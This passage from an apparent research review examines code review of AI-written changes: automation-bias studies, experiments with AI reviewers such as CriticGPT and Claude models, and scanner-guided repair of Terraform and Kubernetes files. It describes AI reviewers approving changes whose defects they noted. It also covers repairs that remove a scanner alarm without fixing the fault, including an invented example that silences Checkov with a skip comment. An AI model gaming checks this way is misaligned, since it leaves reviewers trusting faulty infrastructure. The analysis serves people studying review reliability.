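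It is also unclear which part of the label caused the extra time. A coloured block attracts attention whatever it means, and a prompt gives readers something to compare with the code. To isolate the effect of beliefs about the author, an experiment would need to highlight the unlabelled passages too and show a colleague's request beside them.

Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which longer fixation on faulty code was correlated with finding more faults. But people also look longer at a line because they have noticed something wrong with it, so this correlation can't establish that an extra 15 seconds would help.

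### How reviewers used the prompt

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. One said, "I need to review it all quite carefully anyway". The other 12 had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked readability and style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One test manager who trusted AI more expected more logical errors from people than from AI, but still spent longer on the labelled files.

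Fourteen participants used the prompt. Five treated it as a requirement and compared the code with it, seven treated it as documentation that explained the code, and two did both. Eye-tracking data showed that participants who treated it as a requirement kept looking back and forth between the prompt and the code, while those who used it as documentation usually read it first and then moved on.

For configuration, the first approach is more promising, because many intent errors are visible only to someone who knows the request. Here is the earlier database rule with an invented prompt above it:

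```
# Prompt: "Let the application servers (10.0.4.0/24)
#          connect to the database"
cidr_blocks = ["10.0.0.0/16"]
```

Readers will find the error if they compare the two address ranges, but the comparison won't help if the engineer left the range out of the prompt. Those who assume the comment describes the rule may be less likely to find the error than if there were no comment.

### Labels, tests and decisions to accept

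Khojah and colleagues supplied no tests, so their participants could only read the code. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave ten computer science students tests as well as code. The students reviewed six fixes to JFreeChart, a Java program for drawing charts. For each student, the researchers randomly attributed three fixes to an automated repair tool and three to a human developer.

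Students spent almost the same time under both labels, 348 seconds for the machine label and 350 for the human label. But they looked more at the tests under the machine label and more at the changed code under the human label. The evidence is weak, and one of the main statistics appears to be wrong. The paper reports F(1,5) = 2.149 as significant at the 5 percent level, but that value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2.

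If reviewers really do shift their attention from the text to the automated results, that could be sensible for a program with good tests. Few infrastructure projects have good tests, so a reviewer of configuration who does the same may learn only that the configuration passed validation.

The label made no significant difference to the students' decisions. They accepted 60 percent of the fixes labelled as machine-written and 52 percent of those labelled as human-written, and judged 65 and 60 percent correctly, respectively. But the experiment had only about 30 reviews under each label, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from roughly 20 points in favour of the human label to 30 in favour of the machine label.

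*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from larger experiments. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often. Tang and colleagues told some of their 28 students that a language model had written the code, and those students put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

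Singh and colleagues came closest to testing automation bias directly. They asked 385 developers to accept or reject correct and incorrect revisions, and varied the code's label and complexity. The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions. Developers were more likely to accept incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Khojah and colleagues' participants also looked longest at labelled passages when the code was complex.

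### What the original experiments measured

These results give little support to the idea that an AI label makes reviewers careless. The evidence for automation bias comes mainly from experiments in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it performed better. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the participants were 80 students, half of whom had the computer's help.

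In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its directions when other information contradicted them (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Approving a file with no encryption block because no check flagged it would be an omission error, so a second approver or a warning about automation bias may not prevent it.

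Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots who flew with electronic cockpit displays. Attempts to make the pilots more accountable had no significant effect. Those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer who expects to find an encryption setting might similarly remember seeing one that was missing.

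Spinellis extends the argument to software in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. Programmers working without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it, he argues, but nothing forces a reviewer to understand an AI-written change that has passed its tests. He adds that AI-written faults are harder to notice because they look plausible. This mechanism is reasonable, but he offers no measurements of it.

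In the aviation experiments, the flight computer monitored the instruments, so people could leave the monitoring to it. An AI system that writes a change, by contrast, has not checked it for the reviewer. A scanner that reports no findings, or an AI reviewer that reports no problems, is more like the flight computer. The aviation experiments are therefore better evidence that reviewers may rely too much on a clean report than that they trust AI authors too much.

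Alberdi et al. (2009) also warn that the term "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms, and that training doesn't address all of them. A reviewer may miss an error because they trusted the tool, were tired, or didn't know the setting.

### What reviewers say they trust

Reviewers themselves report distrust. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests:

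| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour usually settle approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases usually settles approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block the change while a doubt remained | 19.4% | 43.9% |

About 65 percent of respondents trusted AI-written changes less, and 11 percent trusted them more. Respondents were more likely to run or inspect the tests of an AI-written change (65.0 percent, against 52.1 percent for a human-written one), though fewer would approve it on that basis. This is consistent with the students' shift of attention towards tests. Respondents used about the same number of checking methods overall, averaging 2.9 for AI-written changes and 3.0 for human-written ones.

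The survey may exaggerate the contrast, because it always asked about human-written changes first and then about AI-written ones on the same page. Respondents were also describing their general habits, not reviewing a particular change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers that seem to come from the same 239 people, so they are not independent support. These respondents did not consider AI authorship alone a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited scope, evidence beyond the automated tests, and somebody who would take responsibility after the merge.

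Reviewers who distrust AI-written code may still lack the time to act on that distrust. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at one large software company, though each question went to only some of them. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Forty-seven percent said this had happened more often since AI-assisted authoring began, and 19 percent said less often. Many also reported larger changes and more pressure to review quickly.

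A reviewer under such pressure may approve a wrong change even without trusting its author. To an observer this looks the same as automation bias, but it needs a different remedy, because a warning about AI errors won't help a reviewer who already expects them and has 20 more changes to read.

### Distrust and detection

Self-reports in the eye-tracking study were unreliable. People who said they treated all code alike still gave labelled passages extra attention, and people who said they had read those passages more thoroughly scanned them the same way as the rest of the code. The 43.9 percent who say they would block a doubtful AI-written change may likewise overestimate how often they do so.

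Records of real reviews are inconclusive. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers of agents' changes approved more and commented less over time. In its own data, however, unreviewed merges became rarer. The rise in approvals could reflect growing complacency or better agents.

Even reviewers who act on their distrust may not get better at detecting errors. If suspicion only makes them reject more changes at random, the changes they approve are no less likely to be wrong, as with the earlier reviewer who read nothing. Suspicion makes approvals safer only if it leads reviewers to look for something that distinguishes wrong changes from correct ones, such as a mismatch with the request.

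Reviewers also need to know which changes an AI system wrote. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 28 developers in a laboratory study could not reliably recognise machine-generated code in short fragments. Most of the agent pull requests in Barrak and colleagues' infrastructure data named the agent only in the commits, where reviewers can easily overlook it. A visible label would solve this at first, but reviewers may stop noticing it once nearly every change has one. In the eye-tracking study, the labelled passages stood out partly because most of the code around them had no label.

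## Experiments with AI reviewers, alone and alongside people

When people can't keep up with AI-written changes, a team can add an AI reviewer, a system that reads each change and reports faults. Some teams let it reject changes by itself, while others have it leave comments for a person, who then decides. Detection and false alarm rates describe the AI reviewer's performance when it acts alone, but when a person decides, the result also depends on how they react to the comments.

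### Developers who started from ChatGPT's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied AI reviewers alongside people, with 29 participants, 28 of them professional developers. The participants reviewed Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 issues across 12 programs. About 70 percent of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it do the wrong thing.

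Most participants reviewed three programs, each under a different condition. For one, they had only the program. For another, they started from a review by ChatGPT (then based on GPT-4), which they could edit, cut or extend. For the third, they started from a complete review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told participants that it was automatic. They did this to imitate a far better AI reviewer than existed in 2024. Each condition produced 24 reviews.

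| Starting point | Planted issues found | All issues reported (mean) | Time (mean) | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 50% (median) | 7.7 | 42 min | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% (median) | 11.8 | 56 min | 3.7 |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 min | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42 percent of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported more issues in total than developers who started without them, but the additional issues were mostly minor, and the two groups had the same median detection rate. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues and 1.6 for the other issues that ChatGPT raised. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16, which, like a wrong port number, is an acceptable value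 in the right place.

The AI reviews saved no time because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The longer average times in the table may be due to chance, since the differences were not statistically significant.

With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on detection. Tufano and colleagues' regression estimate for the effect of ChatGPT's review is almost exactly zero, but if the detection rate is 50 percent unaided, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate with the review runs from about 33 to 66 percent.

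### Anchoring on AI comments

On average, developers kept 89 percent of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews and found few planted issues that it had missed. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review led developers to focus on the places it mentioned. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to what one sees first. They also cite as evidence that developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's reviews.

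The line counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because two people who start from the same comments will overlap even if both search as hard as they would alone, and each program had an average of two reviewers under each condition. The detection rate could also have stayed flat because ChatGPT found the same easy issues that people find unaided, in which case its review would add little even without anchoring. If the AI and the developers had missed issues independently, together they should have found about 71 percent.

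The complete review gives a rough check on how much people stopped searching. It listed all the planted issues, four per program on average, and the final reviews contained 9.6 issues, so developers added 5.6 of their own. Developers working alone reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted, leaving 5.7 others. By this count, developers given the complete review found about as many issues beyond the planted ones as developers working alone.

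Most of the comments may have been right, so developers were not necessarily gullible in keeping 89 percent of them. To measure gullibility, the researchers would have had to plant false comments as well as faults. Developers might also react differently to a tool after using it for months and learning its strengths.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before seeing the AI's comments. This would prevent anchoring but wouldn't save time, and they did not test it. But they also cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing review comments. Seeing the comments first helped people find certain types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

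### CriticGPT and bugs chosen to be hard

OpenAI built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code, to help the people who provide ratings for RLHF, the training method Wen and colleagues studied. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers.

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed their judges. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique.

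These bugs were deliberately hard to find. Contractors inserted them into ChatGPT's code and were told to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The human result is therefore a poor guide to how often people miss ordinary errors. Unlike ordinary ChatGPT, CriticGPT also had the advantage of training on bugs inserted in the same way.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. Gaps in knowledge matter for configuration too, where an AI reviewer that has read the provider's documentation could have an advantage.

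One example shows both the strength and the weakness of such critiques. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer contained a check like this, in simplified form:

```
if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("Access denied")
```

The check accepts `/safedir-old/keys.txt` because that path also begins with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed this out, but it also overstated the severity of other issues, such as the function opening files only for reading.

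CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised petty complaints much more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To see whether people could filter out the false ones, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer, though they still invented more than people working without it.

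OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that other contractors preferred critiques from teams of people and AI to those from unaided people more than 60 percent of the time. But contractors sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about a bug the AI had invented, which research on automation bias calls a commission error.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating dropped substantially in 6 percent of cases. This comparison overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but the first contractor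 had missed many of these faults.

AI help made no significant difference on hard competition problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. The researchers had to generate many solutions with ChatGPT to get suitable pairs, and a single critique usually wasn't enough to find the fault. A coding agent that revises a file until every check passes creates a similar imbalance, because it makes many attempts at a file that the reviewer may read once.

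### Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong changes

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers that decide alone. In November 2026, they gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework. Coding agents had written the changes to resolve reported issues, and all 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. Of these changes, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct, according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

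The models could read the issue and the whole repository, and could write and run their own tests. They had no access to the internet, the official fix or the stricter tests. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. Opus is the largest model and Haiku the smallest.

| Model | Effort | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost per review |
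|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 33% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 53% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 55% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 35% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 40% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 51% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 22% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 36% | 20% | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 49% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 45 percent of the wrong changes. But rejections were usually justified, since most settings rejected only two or three of the 35 correct changes. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 17 percent of agents' Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If Opus reviewed these changes at medium or high effort, for about ten cents each, about 9 percent of the ones it approved would still be wrong.

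The low false alarm rates partly reflect a lack of checking, since a reviewer that approves changes by default will never reject a correct one. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 changes without any recorded reasoning, and six of them were wrong.

Repeating the review is unlikely to help much. When Opus reviewed 20 of the changes again at high effort, it reached the same verdict every time. Different models also tended to catch the same errors. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, with 22 in common.

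### Reviews that described the defect and still passed the change

Across all nine settings, the models accepted wrong changes 290 times. In 111 of these reviews, the written feedback described the defect that made the change wrong, but the model did not treat it as a reason for rejection. Another 64 reviews described the defect in part.

The written feedback is more informative than the verdict. At high effort, Opus rejected 22 of the 55 wrong changes for the right reason and described the defect in another 14 that it accepted. A person who read every comment closely could therefore have learned of the defect in 36 changes, or 65 percent, while a person who saw only the verdicts would have missed those 14. But Shen and colleagues did not count the concerns that the models raised about correct changes, so it is unknown how many harmless warnings someone reading every comment would have to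 read.

Some of these passes may have been right. The instructions were to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the issue may not have required what the failing test checked, a problem similar to the unstated bucket names in Jouini's infrastructure benchmark. Opus at high effort rejected 15 of the remaining 23, or 65 percent. It rejected five of the six changes where the issue clearly required the behaviour. These groups are small, and Opus 5.5 itself judged which requirements the issues contained.

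Familiarity with the code didn't seem to help. Opus could reproduce many of the official Django fixes from the issue text alone, which suggests that they were in its training data. At high effort, it accepted 57 percent of the wrong changes where it could reproduce the whole fix and 31 percent where it could reproduce only part. It may have approved changes that resembled the official fix, but the issues whose fixes it could fully reproduce may also have been harder to review.

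Shen develops a product that uses AI reviewers to approve changes and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the results give little support for relying on AI reviewers alone.

### Conditions under which review agents fail

Detection rates were higher on a larger benchmark, published in October 2026. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 public projects, each with a bug that was later confirmed. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found afterwards. An agent passes if one of its five most important comments identifies the known bug.

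The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in GitHub's command-line tool, caught 71.9 percent of the bugs. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7 percent. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2 percent of those that had got past review and been merged. The second figure is the best evidence here that AI reviewers can add to human review.

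Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50 percent of the bugs, and people and the agent together caught 82.1 percent. Neither figure comes from an experiment with people. The 50 percent follows from how the researchers built the collection, and the combined figure adds the bugs the agent caught in the other half. It assumes that human reviewers would still have found everything they originally found if they had seen the agent's comments, which may not hold if those comments anchor them.

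These rates also aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 5.5. Here, an agent gets credit for mentioning a bug even if it would not have rejected the change. By that standard, Opus 5.5 also reached 65 percent on the Django changes. Every task contains a bug, so the benchmark provides no false alarm rate. Opus 5 left about six comments per review, and if a developer had read only the first comment, detection would have fallen to about 42 percent.

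Yang and colleagues investigated what makes a bug hard to catch by fitting a regression to the results of all ten models they tested. The last column below shows each odds ratio as the detection rate for a bug that an agent would otherwise catch half the time.

| Condition | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug affects usability, not function | 0.454 | 31% |
| The pull request fixes another bug, instead of adding a feature | 0.521 | 34% |
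| The change is larger (by one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.591 | 37% |
| The change mixes more kinds of file | 0.795 | 44% |
| The bug is severe | 1.906 | 66% |
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.621 | 72% |

The agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They spent three quarters of their steps reading and searching, and only 8 percent running code.

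Some agents also accepted the author's explanation of the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the author described what a condition was supposed to do in both a comment and the pull request's description. The condition did something else, but every model accepted it as correct. In another case, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code while checking the rest of the file.

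Performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent on 800 further tasks from two very large private repositories. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1 percent in the public projects. That difference accounts for a fifth of the drop. Another likely reason is that the models had never seen this code in training.

### Better reviewers and the people who read their comments

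The 2024 experiments understate what AI reviewers can do now, partly because models have improved a great deal since then. ChatGPT and CriticGPT also critiqued only a short piece of code, without looking through a repository or running tests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI later put into use, and say that CriticGPT was unsuitable for practical deployment. When they gave GPT-5 access to the repository and let it run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

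The 2024 findings about people may hold for longer than those about AI models, because a developer still has to read, understand and check each comment, however good the model that wrote it. In the 29-developer experiment, even the complete review, which resembled what a much better AI reviewer might produce, saved no time. But people may trust comments more as the comments become more reliable. They may therefore be more prone with today's AI reviewers than with ChatGPT in 2024 to the omission errors seen in the aviation experiments, overlooking problems that the tool does not flag.

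Field data suggest that developers still don't accept every AI review comment. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined AI review comments in several hundred Python projects on GitHub. People resolved about 71 percent of 53,086 comments, which usually means somebody marked the discussion as resolved. When developers explained why they left a comment unresolved, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the code was deliberate. The strongest predictor of resolution was whether the comment included a ready-made code suggestion, perhaps because one is easy to accept. These figures don't show how many of the resolved comments were correct.

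Inside OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7 percent of the AI reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They set the reviewer to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. In their account, a comment should be worth more than it costs:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

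Suppose a comment has a 30 percent chance of being correct, checking it takes half an hour, and recovering from a false alarm takes another half hour. If a correct comment saves one hour, commenting loses 0.55 hours on average. If it prevents an outage that would take ten hours to repair, commenting saves 2.15 hours on average. A reviewer of network rules or permissions should therefore need less evidence to comment than a reviewer of a small internal script.

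This setting also affects how to interpret a review with no comments. The fewer doubtful comments a reviewer makes, the less evidence a clean review gives that the change is correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. If a configuration change has also passed validation, an engineer may see two reassuring results and no reason to compare the file with the request.

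### What carries over to configuration

None of these tests measured how well AI reviewers detect errors in configuration. The 29 developers reviewed small programs, CriticGPT's evaluation used answers that were mostly Python, and the Claude 5.5 test drew only on Django. Yang and colleagues discarded comments on files other than source code when they collected the bugs that people had caught before merging. They warn that results may differ for code that relies heavily on configuration.

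Their regression suggests that review agents would have difficulty with the many intent errors that aren't visible in the diff. Mixed pull requests like those Soualhi and Suleiman studied are harder for the agents too, but small changes, such as a few lines of Terraform, are easier.

When reviewing configuration, an AI reviewer also loses one of its better tools, the ability to demonstrate an error. In the Claude 5.5 test, 216 of the 232 rejections included a demonstration, such as an input and the wrong output it produced, or a command and its result. A reviewer usually can't demonstrate an error in a firewall rule without deploying the rule, so it has to argue from the text, and a person then has to judge the argument.

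The Selenium error has a close parallel in Terraform. In this invented example, an AI system has written two lines for a database on AWS:

```
# Encrypt all traffic to the database
storage_encrypted = true
```

The setting exists, its value is valid, and a scanner that checks for disk encryption will pass it. But it encrypts only the stored data, and encrypting the traffic requires a different setting. An AI reviewer that relies on the comment to tell what the line does will approve it, and a person who reads that approval may approve it too.

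## What automated checks catch in AI-written infrastructure files

A policy scanner tests only the setting itself, so a comment that wrongly describes the setting doesn't change the result. Checkov's policy index has a separate rule for encrypting traffic to AWS databases, so a scan could flag a database whose author encrypted only the disk. A scan also takes seconds and gives the same result every time.

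Researchers have mostly studied scanners by giving a model a file with a known finding, asking it for a corrected version, and scanning the result. These experiments measure which repairs pass the scan, so they show what the scanner catches only if someone also determines which repairs were correct.

### Three gates built on one scanner

Chauhan, whose experiment produced the wrong disk-encryption repair, used 70 faulty files. Fifty were for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications in containers across many machines. Each file broke a different Checkov rule. Three models repaired every file under three procedures, which makes 630 runs. A repair counted as verified if it passed three gates:

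| Gate | Condition | A bad repair that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Checkov can parse the file | One that uses an attribute that doesn't exist |
| Resolution | The original rule no longer fails anywhere in the file | One that deletes the faulty resource |
| Regression | No rule fails that did not fail before | One that gives a second resource a fault the file already had elsewhere |

The examples in the last column follow from how the gates work and are not cases from the experiment. The syntax gate is weaker than Terraform's own validation because Checkov's parser doesn't compare attribute names with the provider's schema. The regression gate compares lists of rule numbers for the whole file, so if one storage bucket was already unencrypted, a repair that removes encryption from another bucket adds no new number to the list.

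A model could also silence the scanner. Checkov lets engineers turn off a rule for one resource with a comment, as in this invented repair:

```
resource "aws_launch_configuration" "lc" {
  #checkov:skip=CKV_AWS_8:Encrypted elsewhere
  associate_public_ip_address = true
}
```

Checkov then reports the rule as skipped, and the resolution gate checks only for failed rules. Chauhan doesn't report any repair of this kind, but he describes reading by hand only the failed repairs from the feedback procedure.

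In the plain procedure, the model received the file and a general instruction to fix the security fault, without being told what the fault was. In the second procedure, the prompt named the rule, the resource and the line numbers, and the model had to answer in a fixed format. The feedback procedure began with the same detailed prompt. If the repair failed a gate, the model got its failed attempt back with Checkov's output, and could try twice more. These are the shares of the 50 Terraform files that passed all three gates:

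| Model | Plain | Rule named | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every Terraform repair parsed, so all the failures were caught by the other two gates. Most failed repairs left the original finding in place. The regression gate, which checks for new findings, caught fewer failures. With feedback, Sonnet cleared the original finding in 38 files but introduced a new one in four of them. A pipeline that checked only the original finding would have accepted those four.

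Models did worse when the prompt named the fault. Chauhan suggests that the fixed answer format caused errors, and that the models focused on the named resource and missed the same fault elsewhere in the file. If the second explanation is right, some of these failures were correct answers to the prompt, which pointed to one resource, but the gate required the rule to pass for all of them.

Opus repaired 17 files at the first attempt, 28 more at the second, after feedback from the scanner, and one more at the third. In some of the 28, the first attempt may have fixed the named resource correctly but left the same fault in others, which the scanner then reported. Pointing out these remaining faults is useful in practice, but it's different from correcting a misunderstanding.

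Repair success varied widely by type of fault. Adding encryption usually takes one setting, and across the three models, 83 percent of repairs for missing encryption passed under the plain procedure and 97 percent passed with feedback. For resources exposed to the public, the figures were 17 and 94 percent. Insecure defaults remained difficult, with 47 percent of repairs passing even with feedback. No model could repair a file that broke CKV2_AWS_33, which according to Checkov's index requires a web firewall in front of a type of AWS interface. Satisfying this rule requires connecting several resources correctly.

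The Kubernetes files were easier. Both Claude models passed all the gates on all 20 files under every procedure. Maverick passed on 45 percent with the plain prompt, 95 percent when told the rule and 100 percent with feedback. Chauhan attributes the difference to the simpler structure of Kubernetes files, which often describe a single application.

### When the same scanner guides and scores a repair

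Feedback raised the pass rates considerably, but both the feedback and the pass/fail results came from Checkov. The higher rates therefore show that models can use Checkov's output to pass its checks, but the repaired infrastructure may still not have done what its owner wanted.

In an invented example, each attempt has a 40 percent chance of being right and a 5 percent chance of being wrong but passing the automated checks. The other 55 percent fail the checks and go back to the model, with the same chances on each new attempt.

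| Attempts allowed | Files that pass, of 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| 3 | 83 | 74 | 9 | 11% |

The pass rate nearly doubles, but a file that passes is no more likely to be right. If difficult files are easier for models to get past the scanner than to fix, a larger share of the files that pass will be wrong.

Chauhan concludes that verification matters more than the choice of model, because Maverick with feedback beat Opus without it (70 to 46 percent) at about a twelfth of the cost per passing repair. Each passing repair cost at most five cents, so this is good evidence that feedback is worth having. It is weaker evidence about whether the repairs are correct, because the experiment did not test correctness separately. Chauhan lists human evaluation of whether repairs preserve the original intent as future work.

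Using more scanners would catch more faults, but a repair that passes all of them can still change something the application needs. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) counted a repair as correct if it fitted the Kubernetes schema and three scanners no longer flagged it. By this test, the best model alone corrected 89.06 percent of files, and a hybrid system that also enforced the schema automatically corrected 98.50 percent.

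The schema enforcement could itself cause such a change, because it removes invalid sections and fills in missing required fields with default values. In this invented Kubernetes network rule, the author wants to admit a range of addresses except for one part of it, but has misspelled `except`:

```
ipBlock:
  cidr: 10.0.0.0/16
  exept:
    - 10.0.9.0/24
```

Reporting an error would be safer than deleting the unknown field, because deleting it makes the file valid and the rule then admits the addresses that the author meant to exclude.

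An experimenter can test whether feedback improves more than the score on the check that supplied it by guiding the repair with one check and judging the result with another. Jouini's staged test from July 2026, which runs validation, a plan and then intent rules, comes close to this. When GPT-4o could look up documentation and retry after errors, validation failures fell from 27 to 8 of the 186 tasks and plan failures from 19 to 7. Intent failures rose from 9 to 14, while the number of files that yielded a plan rose from 140 to 171, so the share of those files that failed the intent rules went from 6 to 8 percent.

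The difference is small, and most of the 14 failures came from unstated naming requirements, but the direction matches the invented example.

Jouini's counts also show how much of the work each stage does. The table divides the files that each model got wrong at its first attempt, without documentation, by the stage that rejected them:

| Model | Files rejected | By validation | By the plan | By intent rules |
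|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 160 | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 109 | 70% | 14% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Validation and planning together caught 94 percent of the small Qwen model's failures but only 60 percent of GPT-5.4's. Even if half of GPT-5.4's intent failures were benchmark errors, a quarter of its remaining failures would still have passed both checks.

### Repairs of real-world Terraform code

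Chauhan's files were short test cases. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, also used real-world code. They gave three older models 28 Terraform modules (self-contained sets of files) with one planted fault each and 68 modules from public GitHub projects. Each model produced one repair per module. These are the results for the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| Check | Repairs that passed, of 96 | Share |
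|---|---|---|
| The original finding is gone | 80 | 83.3% |
| A full Checkov scan finds nothing | 10 | 10.4% |
| `terraform validate` succeeds | 87 | 90.6% |
| `terraform plan` succeeds | 38 | 39.6% |
| Plans from before and after can be compared | 37 | 38.5% |

Alsaid and colleagues' conclusion that clearing one finding is a poor test of success is reasonable, but their main evidence, the drop from 83.3 to 10.4 percent, doesn't support it. The full scan also counted faults already in the module before the repair, while the prompt told the model to address only the named finding and leave unrelated resources alone. A model that followed these instructions would still fail the full scan on any module with another fault. Chauhan's regression gate is fairer because it counts only new findings.

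The low rate for plans is also weak evidence about the repairs, because many of the GitHub modules could not produce a plan even before a model changed them. The test environment lacked things they depended on. When the researchers added supporting files and settings, the number of GitHub modules with comparable plans rose from 14 to 45 of 68. Jouini similarly found that four tasks failed because they referred to a zip file that didn't exist in the test environment. A team that plans changes to its own infrastructure, with its own credentials and files, should have far fewer such failures.

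Depending on the model, 4 to 9 percent of repairs failed `terraform validate`. Some of the repairs that Chauhan counted as verified might also have failed it, because his syntax check only required Checkov to parse the file.

### A disputed claim about deceptive repairs

Alsaid and colleagues could compare the plans for 37 repairs. Human judges decided whether each repair had removed the fault or only the alarm, and called the second kind a deceptive fix. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

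| Group | Repairs judged | Real fix | Deceptive | Finding still present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| GitHub modules, original setup | 14 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| GitHub modules, with added support | 31 | 28 | 0 | 3 |

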